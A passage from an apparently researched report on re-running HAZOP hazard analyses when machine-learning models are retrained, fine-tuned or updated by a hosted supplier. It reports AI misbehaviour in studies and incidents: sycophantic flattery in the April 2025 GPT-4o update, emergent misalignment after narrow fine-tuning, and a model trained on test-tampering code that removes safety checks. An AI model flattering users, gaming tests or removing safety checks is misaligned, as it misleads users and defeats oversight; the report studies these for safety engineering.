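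A change of architecture would affect more of the study. For instance, the team would have to review the pooling row again if the developers moved to a newer YOLO with different layers. If the layers and settings stay the same, the team can keep the row after checking that the setting also suits the new images.

### Working out a value for X

The published rows leave X as a letter. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, part of the same project, set out how to derive such a number and test a detector against it. They combine HAZOP with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident. The procedure runs as follows:

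1. List what the mission requires, such as keeping a safe distance from pipelines and docking reliably.
2. Run a HAZOP on departures from those requirements, and repeat it if a mitigation introduces a new requirement.
3. Turn the rows into chains of events. One chain runs from misclassifying an object to coming too close to it.
4. Join the chains into fault trees.
5. Decide how often each accident is tolerable, then work back to the highest failure probability that each component may have.
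6. Estimate the learned component's failure probability, and retrain it if the figure is too high.

Dong and colleagues suggest setting the tolerable accident rate by comparing the vehicle with the human divers and remote operators who would otherwise do the work. They warn that historical data on human performance may be lacking and urge the industry to collect it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the operator tolerates one collision with the dock in 10,000 dockings, and a collision happens only if the detector misclassifies the cage and the acoustic guidance also fails. If the acoustic guidance fails in one docking in 100, independently of the detector, then the detector may misclassify the cage in at most one docking in 100, so X is 99 percent.

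To test a detector against this limit, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that it misclassifies the next input it meets in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i \, \lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The mix of inputs expected in use is called the operational profile. They count an input as the image in which an object first comes into view, so each docking supplies one. The table replaces the many tiny cells with three broad conditions, again with invented figures.

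| Condition | Share of dockings | Old version's error rate | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water, clean cage | 70% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Murky water, clean cage | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Overgrown cage | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 1.32% | 0.49% |

Only the new version meets the 1 percent limit, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the old one in clear water.

Real images have too many cells to test each one, so for the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image of 256 by 256 pixels into eight numbers and estimated how common each kind of image was. They then sampled small neighbourhoods around collected images and measured how often slight disturbances led to a wrong answer.

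Dong and colleagues use the loop in step 6 to bring a model up to its target. The same calculation works for a version that replaces one already in service. The engineers keep the list of hazards and the fault tree, estimate the new version's error rates and compare the total with the limit. Dong and colleagues also suggest updating the operational profile from live data and watching for sudden changes in it. Such a change could be a measured trigger for re-analysis, and the monitoring would catch some forms of drift.

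### What the recalculation misses

The method gives a figure only for classification. Dong and colleagues note that a detector must also locate an object, detect it in time and keep track of it, but leave these tasks to future work. A retrained detector that always recognises the cage but draws its bounding box off-centre could therefore pass with a perfect score.

The result also depends on the operational profile, which they estimate from collected data, assuming that the data represent real use. They acknowledge that this may be false, since developers often balance a training set so that it contains enough examples of every category. The 2,000 new images create this problem. If they make up half of the combined set, and the engineers estimate the profile from it without correction, overgrown cages will appear to account for half of all dockings. With the error rates in the table, the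 new version's total would rise to about 1.2 percent, and an acceptable detector would fail. A set with too few overgrown cages would cause the more dangerous mistake of passing an unacceptable detector.

Conditions that nobody has photographed are harder to deal with. For simple data, Dong and colleagues label a cell that has no data by taking a vote among the model's predictions. They acknowledge that this fails where the model performs very badly, because its errors would then count as correct answers. For images, they sample only around data they already have, so the total leaves out unfamiliar conditions.

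The fault tree may also now be wrong. Its limit of 1 percent depends on the detector and the acoustic guidance failing independently, but the growth on the cage could also smother the acoustic beacon. Suppose the overall acoustic failure rate is still one in 100, but all the failures occur at overgrown cages, in 20 percent of those dockings. The chance of both systems failing is then 5 percent × 2 percent × 20 percent, or two in 10,000 dockings, which is twice the tolerable rate. The engineers would have recalculated the detector's reliability correctly but still approved a vehicle that misses its safety target.

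Recalculation also cannot add a row to the HAZOP. After retraining on many images of overgrown cages, the detector might treat weed as the sign of a dock and send the vehicle towards an overgrown pipeline. Tests on images of the cage would not reveal this fault. A team applying the guide word OTHER THAN to the detector's output might think of it, so it is worth holding at least a short review even when the retrained detector passes every numerical test.

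How engineers summarise the results also matters. Dong and colleagues compared two versions of the vehicle's detector in simulation, using images of six objects. They trained one version normally and the other with adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images to make a model less sensitive to small disturbances. By their estimate, adversarial training made misclassification less likely. But the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell in testing from 0.91 to 0.71 for the docking cage and by between 0.01 and 0.06 for the other five objects.

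The results do not contradict each other, because average precision includes how well boxes are placed, while the reliability estimate gives weight to resistance to disturbances. But docking depends on the cage, and an operator who looked only at the overall estimate would have installed a detector that was considerably worse at finding it. The HILLS row requires reliability above X "for critical objects", which prevents this mistake if the team reads it strictly. The team needs a separate figure for each critical object, and a new version should have to meet the requirement for every one.

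In a companion test on a real ground robot that recognises traffic signs, adversarial training cut average precision for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. The reliability estimate did show the problem in this test, and Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training could make a detector less reliable if it reduced accuracy too much.

### Hazard analysis of the training data

The overgrown cage was missing from the original training set, and someone might have found this gap before the vehicle entered the water. To find such gaps early, Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert proposed in the Journal of System Safety's *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023) that developers analyse the hazards of a data set before collecting it, and use the analysis to decide which data to collect. They had aircraft and other safety-critical systems in mind, and the US Army's aviation and missile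 research centre funded the work.

Carter and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis as their example technique. It considers each way a part can fail and works out the effect on the larger system. Here the parts are the features, sources and samples in the data. They suggest CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,469 entries, as a template for the table. Computer vision experts produced the checklist by applying guide words to the things that can go wrong when a machine interprets an image. Each entry gives a location, a guide word, a consequence and a risk. Carter and colleagues would add the expected effect on the model and, where possible, a probability.

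Developers would then compare the data set with the table. For every serious entry the data do not cover, they could create synthetic images or require another part of the system to handle the problem. They would report any remaining gaps to the certification authority. A table for the docking vehicle might have an entry for a cage partly hidden by weed, and developers would have seen from the start that the data set had no such images. Recent robustness tests suggest further entries. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) tested the newer YOLO versions 8 to 12 on simulated underwater images with low contrast, blur, noise, green or blue colour casts, and enhancement to resemble clean water.

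Carter and colleagues also propose that when model development or verification leads to a change in the data set, developers should re-examine the data requirements, the system's safety requirements and the definition of its operating conditions. If any of those change, the tests should change too. They wrote this about development, but it is easy to apply to a model in service. For example, an operator who added 2,000 images of an overgrown cage would have to check whether the vehicle's approved operating conditions include overgrown cages.

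This trigger is easy to apply because a developer can hardly add images to a training set without knowing it. But a developer can change a model considerably without changing the data set, as the adversarial training shows. The trigger also sets no minimum number of new images, and a team that reopened its safety requirements for every ten images would soon stop taking the exercise seriously. Carter and colleagues propose the method but report no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet of how many dangerous gaps it finds or how much work it takes.

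### The missing comparison

No known study has run a HAZOP before and after a model update and compared the rows. A search of one large preprint server for a HAZOP repeated after an update returned only the two papers on the underwater vehicle, and neither makes that comparison. Companies may have done so privately, and the search could have missed work published elsewhere. Qi, who was first author on HILLS, has since worked on a different technique, systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions and their causes. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers on it.

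The gap matters because the verdicts on the four rows above rest on reasoning alone. Nobody knows what share of a worksheet a typical retraining invalidates, or whether engineers can predict which rows those will be. Kenny could count the risks that successive refinery HAZOPs found. An equivalent study might give one team the old worksheet and a description of the retraining, and ask it to mark the rows that need work. Another team would analyse the new version without seeing the old worksheet. Changes that appeared only in the second team's worksheet would show what a review limited to the update had missed. Some of these differences would come from the teams themselves, so the researchers would also need two teams to analyse the same unchanged model to measure that effect.

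## Experiments on what retraining and fine-tuning change

Machine-learning researchers have compared models before and after changes, but they have not done the same for HAZOP worksheets. Their experiments bear on three assumptions that could lead a team to keep a row it should reopen: that two models with the same test score behave alike, that a better model still gets right everything the old one did, and that a change to one node affects only that node. The researchers were not studying HAZOP, so applying their results to worksheet rows takes some extra reasoning.

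### Same recipe, same score, different behaviour

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Engineers often treat the seed as unimportant because changing it barely affects the score on the usual test.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined what else the random seed affects. They trained 50 models of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, varying only the seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, badly degraded copies, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

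| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which would perform best on degraded ones. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still varied widely on images with altered contrast.

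D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the developers kept out of training. They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, where $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on a disease and $D$ is the average number of days they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate

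$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

so early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.1 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 15 percent of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second only about 1.5 percent. Nothing in the early data favours either forecast, so the result depends on where the fitting procedure happens to start.

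The same problem appeared in models for practical use. D'Amour and colleagues produced ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random starting point of fine-tuning. They compared two versions on calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. Calibration was nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for a fifth type that was not in it. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT all scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

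If a HAZOP team keeps a safeguard because the retrained model matches the old model's test score, it is assuming that the two models also behave alike in conditions the test did not cover. These results undermine that assumption even for the mildest possible retraining, in which the data, architecture and settings all stay the same. They also weaken the case for treating a retrained model as a replacement in kind.

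D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for each behaviour an application requires. The refinery's row-by-row tests would do this. Its engineers could also train five versions of the valve model with different random seeds and run the NO-flow tests on each. If the results varied widely, the team would know that the model's behaviour in that row depended partly on chance. Agreement among the five versions would be reassuring, but only about the conditions tested.

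The effect in the table is probably larger than it would be in everyday use. The degraded images had the highest of several levels of damage, and the models varied only about twice as much on ObjectNet as on a comparable set of ordinary photographs. In a similar test of a model for skin conditions, sampling noise could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

### New errors in a better model

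Suppose engineers test two versions of a model on the same 1,000 inputs. The old version makes 50 errors and the new one makes 40. The new version has corrected 30 of the old errors but made 20 errors on inputs that the old version got right:

$$50 - 30 + 20 = 40$$

Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent despite the 20 new errors. The change reflects only the difference between errors fixed and errors added, so very different updates can have the same score.

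| Old errors fixed | New errors added | Total errors after the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 96% |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | 96% |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 96% |

As with the refinery's archived readings, where the errors fall matters more for a HAZOP than how many there are, so even a more accurate model can make the plant more dangerous. To find the new errors, the engineers have to keep the old version's answer to every test input and compare it with the new version's.

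In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these new errors negative flips. When they replaced the image classifier ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24 to 25.85 percent, but 4.89 percent of the test images were negative flips. For every 1,000 images, the larger model corrected about 93 errors and added about 49. Two copies of the same network with different random starts, both 78.3 percent accurate, differed on 10.4 percent of images. Swapping one for the other would add new errors on about 5 percent of images without improving accuracy.

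Recent language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of several models with publicly available weights. The table gives four of their results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
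| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MBPP, short programs | +2.2 points | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH, harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

Sheng and Lu divide the new errors by the number of answers the old model got right, while Yan and colleagues divide by the number of all inputs. The 20 new errors in the example above would be 2.1 percent by the first method and 2.0 percent by the second. The two rates are much further apart when the old model is often wrong, so anyone who sets a limit on new errors should state which rate the limit applies to.

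These were small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and they answered the multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The new errors on those questions were concentrated where the old model had low confidence, so some of the correct answers that were lost may have been lucky guesses. Low confidence predicted new errors less well in mathematics and programming.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) compared language models, including newer commercial ones, by changing the model and keeping the prompt the same. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grades with those of human assessors. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini, 28.0 percent of the judgements went from right to wrong. They describe this as a share of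 the older model's correct judgements, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points, which is possible only if it is a share of all judgements. On that reading, GPT-5 mini misjudged about half of the passages that GPT-4o mini had judged correctly.

The smallest change they report was 2.3 percent, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Some of this may be random variation. The researchers ran each Gemini Flash model three times, and overall accuracy hardly changed between runs, but individual grades may still have varied. Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion, so a new disagreement with a human assessor is less serious than a wrong valve setting.

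The effect of the update also depended on the prompt. With a second prompt, which made the models grade each passage against a list of questions, the switch to GPT-5 mini raised accuracy slightly but still turned 11.5 percent of judgements from right to wrong. A supplier's test results may therefore be a poor guide to how an update will perform in a customer's system. Yu and colleagues conclude that users need to revalidate their prompts after every model update. In a HAZOP study, any change in the version number, however small, would then be a trigger for retesting.

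Results from Llama models also matter for plants that count a return to the old version of a model as a safeguard. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7 percent of judgements from right to wrong, but moving back turned 21.8 percent from right to wrong, because it undid the newer model's improvements. A plant that installs an update to fix one hazard and then reverts because of another will bring back the first. The HAZOP worksheet should record this consequence before anyone has to decide in a hurry whether to revert.

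### Methods that reduce new errors

Developers can train a new model to preserve the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual measure of error that training tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{usual}} + \sum_i (\alpha + \beta c_i)\, d_i$$

For each training example $i$, $d_i$ measures how far the new model's output is from the old model's, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight $\alpha$ keeps the new model generally close to the old one, and $\beta$ adds a penalty for departing from the old model's correct answers. The best results came with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta$ between 5 and 10.

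When Yan and colleagues used one version of the method to move from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, new errors per 1,000 images fell from about 49 to 29. But total errors rose from about 259 to 263, because the new model also corrected about 25 fewer of the old errors. That trade-off could suit a plant whose staff have built safeguards around the old model's known weaknesses. If the update is meant to fix one of those weaknesses, however, the method might preserve it.

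Yan and colleagues got better results by replacing both the old and the new model with ensembles, which average the outputs of 16 separately trained networks. New errors fell to about 16 per 1,000 images with no loss of accuracy, but the plant would have to run 16 networks instead of one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that other researchers have tried training under a fixed limit on new errors, or choosing between the old and new models' answers for each input.

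Choosing between the old and new models' answers requires some way to recognise a likely new error without knowing the right answer. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's, and found none that worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of inputs to the old model. Only one of the three cases they report showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems. This is weak evidence because the gain amounts to about three problems.

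None of these methods removes new errors completely, so a HAZOP team should treat them as ways to make a cause less likely. The refinery could also reject any version that makes a new error on the tests for its most serious rows. It would need many tests, because a model that fails in 1 percent of cases still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

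HAZOP teams divide a system into nodes because they expect the effects of most changes to follow a traceable path. A new pump affects the next node through flow, pressure or temperature, and the team can follow those effects on the drawing. Experiments on language models have found changes in behaviour that have no such path.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, they presented much the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it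 seems to matter.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight further subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers through reinforcement learning, instead of giving it examples to copy, had a similar effect.

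To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them.

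They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the patterns for characters who would give such answers, which also brings out those characters' other behaviour. Later experiments support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a related part of the model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero.

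### How likely the effect is in practice

Most of these experiments used data deliberately filled with bad answers. Wang and colleagues also tried mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were wrong, while for code it did not appear until 75 percent was insecure. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, such as faulty mathematics and insecure code from public projects. After they excluded versions of the model that had become incoherent, fewer than 1 percent of the answers were misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on records containing some errors is therefore unlikely to reproduce the dramatic results of the original experiment by accident.

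*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models also vary widely in how easily the effect appears, with no clear link to model size. However, it used only one seed for each combination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is uneven across questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will get worse. If this result replicates, a review team might one day use such predictions to choose which rows to test first.

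Less dramatic side effects may be more common. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. A team that lists such refusals as a safeguard needs to retest them after any fine-tuning, even if it has checked every training example.

The choice of test also matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming solutions that cheated by tampering with the tests. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to their main set of questions, so a plant that used only those questions would have approved it. But the model was more likely than a comparison model to answer confidently when it lacked the necessary tools, and to remove safety checks in test scenarios.

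Correcting the problem afterwards may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned code model on secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent within 35 training steps. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a different model after training it on good financial advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. This does not disprove the earlier result, since the model and data were different. Still, a team should not count a short corrective fine-tuning as a safeguard until someone has tested it on the model in question.

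### One model in several nodes

Suppose the refinery uses the same language model to draft maintenance instructions and to explain alarms to operators. A HAZOP team would probably treat these as two nodes, since their purposes and users differ. If staff fine-tune the model on old maintenance instructions, the change request will mention only the first node. But both tasks use the same weights, so the alarm explanations may change too. The team would not see this connection on the drawing.

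The safest rule is to reopen the relevant rows for every node that uses the fine-tuned model, which requires the refinery to keep a list of everywhere it uses each model. The refinery could also run a separate copy of the model for each task and fine-tune only the copy that writes maintenance instructions. The alarm explanations would then come from unchanged weights, and the team could leave those rows closed unless the new instructions affected them in some other way.

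## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and developers' triggers for re-evaluation

A refinery can keep one copy of a model unchanged only if it controls the weights. Many firms instead use a hosted model, which the supplier runs and can change. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

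### What OpenAI changed

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that account thin but compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

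OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the weight given to each signal.

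The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback can favour answers that agree with the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

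As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.2 points. If only one new signal is added, the frank answer still scores 0.1 points higher overall, but if both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher and training starts to push the model toward flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual signals or weights.

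### The tests it passed

This resembles creeping change in a chemical plant, except that OpenAI did test the combined result.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
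| Expert spot checks | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | How a small number of users responded to the new version | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its published principles for the model discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In HAZOP terms, the company knew about the deviation but had no test for it.

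The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault because it measured user approval, and training on user approval was part of the problem. The expert testers could have been a more independent check, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

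### Withdrawal and promises

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

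OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

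### The same week at a customer's plant

Suppose the refinery's alarm explainer uses whichever version of GPT-4o is in ChatGPT. Its HAZOP might contain this row:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Hosted model that explains alarms |
| Design intent | Explain what an alarm means, and correct an operator who has misread it |
| Deviation | OTHER THAN: the model agrees with a wrong diagnosis |
| Causes | The operator includes a guess in the question |
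| Consequences | The operator ignores a genuine high-level alarm |
| Safeguards | The model corrected 98 percent of wrong guesses in tests; written alarm procedures |

An operator might ask the model whether an alarm is just the faulty sensor again, especially if the alarm sounds as often as the one at Fawley. A sycophantic model would be more likely to agree, so the update could have invalidated the first safeguard while the rest of the row stayed correct.

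Nobody at the refinery proposed a change, so its management-of-change procedure never started. Yet OpenAI changed the refinery's system at least three times between Thursday and Tuesday: it installed new weights, altered the system prompt and restored the old weights. During the rollout and the rollback, two operators could have been using different versions. With the announcements that OpenAI promised, the refinery would know that an update was coming but could not refuse it.

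### Fixed versions, retirement dates and regression tests

Many suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model and keep using it, which is known as pinning. OpenAI's accounts concern GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a firm whose software called a pinned version should not have been affected by the update. Pinning fixes the weights, but the customer cannot inspect them to confirm that they have not changed. The supplier can also still change the content filters or the software that runs the model. Pinning does not protect against drift either. For example, if the refinery renumbers its alarms, a pinned model may explain the wrong ones.

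Suppliers eventually retire pinned versions, usually on a date they publish in advance. This notice is the closest thing a customer gets to a change request, since it identifies the change and leaves time for tests. The change may be large, however, because a firm that had skipped five updates would face their combined effect at once. Retirement also removes a safeguard, because the refinery can no longer go back to the old version if the new one causes trouble.

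A regression test repeats the same questions and compares the answers with earlier ones. A customer that doesn't know when its supplier changes the model has to run the tests on a schedule, and can miss a version that is released and withdrawn between two tests. A refinery that tested every Wednesday would have missed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because it would have tested on 23 April, the day before the rollout began, and on 30 April, the day after the rollback finished.

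The number of questions also affects how reliable the check is. Suppose the old version wrongly agrees with the operator in 2 percent of cases and the new one in 10 percent, and the refinery asks 50 questions a day and investigates if it finds three or more wrong agreements. It would miss the bad version on about 11 percent of days and raise a false alarm on about 8 percent of days with the old version, or roughly twice a month. With 200 questions a day and an investigation at ten or more wrong agreements, both rates fall below 1 percent.

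OpenAI missed the problem despite having far more tests than any customer will have, but the refinery needs to test only the behaviour in its own worksheet. For the row above, staff could put a wrong diagnosis in each question and count how often the model corrects it.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Researchers were already measuring changes in hosted models in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first draft of their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and that the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent.

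The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study confused behaviour with capability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The June version had switched to answering "not prime" almost every time. Many of its programs failed because it added formatting marks around the code, and the study did not check whether the code itself was correct.

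Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent in the June version, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step, which is also a change in behaviour.

The objection is a good one if the question is whether GPT-4 had become less capable, but a HAZOP team cares about how the model behaves. If the refinery's software feeds the model's output straight into another program, unexpected formatting can stop that program even when the model is as capable as before. Distinguishing capability from behaviour does help engineers choose a remedy. They can fix formatting by stripping out the marks or rewriting a prompt, but if the model has lost the underlying ability, they probably need a different version.

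### What obliges a developer to look again

Customers depend partly on the developer to reassess a model when it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards when a model reached a High or Critical threshold of dangerous capability. A change in how readily the model agreed with people would not have crossed either threshold.

Four other sets of rules are worth testing against the update, although none governed it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already existed at the time of the update but covers only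 Anthropic's models. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, describes safeguards at each stage of a model's use and a review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Rules | What sets them off | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks is materially weaker; six-monthly updates for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Systemic risks |
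| Anthropic's policy, as of April 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines training compute with better methods, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Help with weapons of mass destruction; automated AI research |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |
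| OpenAI's stage reviews | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release | Misuse and misaligned behaviour |

The EU Code's wording fits the April update best. It lists material changes in a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances as grounds for updating the developer's report, and gives further post-training as an example of what can cause such changes. Propensities are tendencies, such as a tendency to agree, and affordances are what the model has the means to do. A developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that triggers a report update.

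Even so, the Code would probably not have stopped the release. OpenAI expected a subtle change and had mostly good test results, so it would have had little reason beforehand to think the model's risks had changed materially. Ordinary flattery also may not count as a systemic risk. The Code lists serious incidents and near misses as grounds for an update too, and the events of that weekend might have qualified, but by then the model was already in use. OpenAI would send the updated report to the EU's AI Office but not to the refinery.

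The Code requires developers to state in advance the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they have grounds to update the report. A HAZOP team could borrow this idea by adding a similar column to its worksheet. For the alarm explainer, the entry might be "the version changes, or the model corrects fewer than 95 percent of wrong guesses".

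OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to show how its practices align with the Code and the California law. The framework allows OpenAI to skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the Code allows this only if the model's propensities and affordances have also stayed the same. Under the framework, OpenAI could therefore skip the update for a model that had become more sycophantic but no more capable. The framework also says that OpenAI "may" carry out lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. These would suit an update like April's, but OpenAI does not commit to carrying them out.

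Under Anthropic's April 2025 rule, the compute test would almost certainly not have triggered a re-evaluation of the GPT-4o update. The six-month test might have, because GPT-4o had been in service for nearly a year, but that depends on when the developer had last done a full assessment. The re-evaluation would have tested for dangerous capabilities, and a model could pass it while agreeing with everything an operator typed. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports, which also focus on catastrophic harm.

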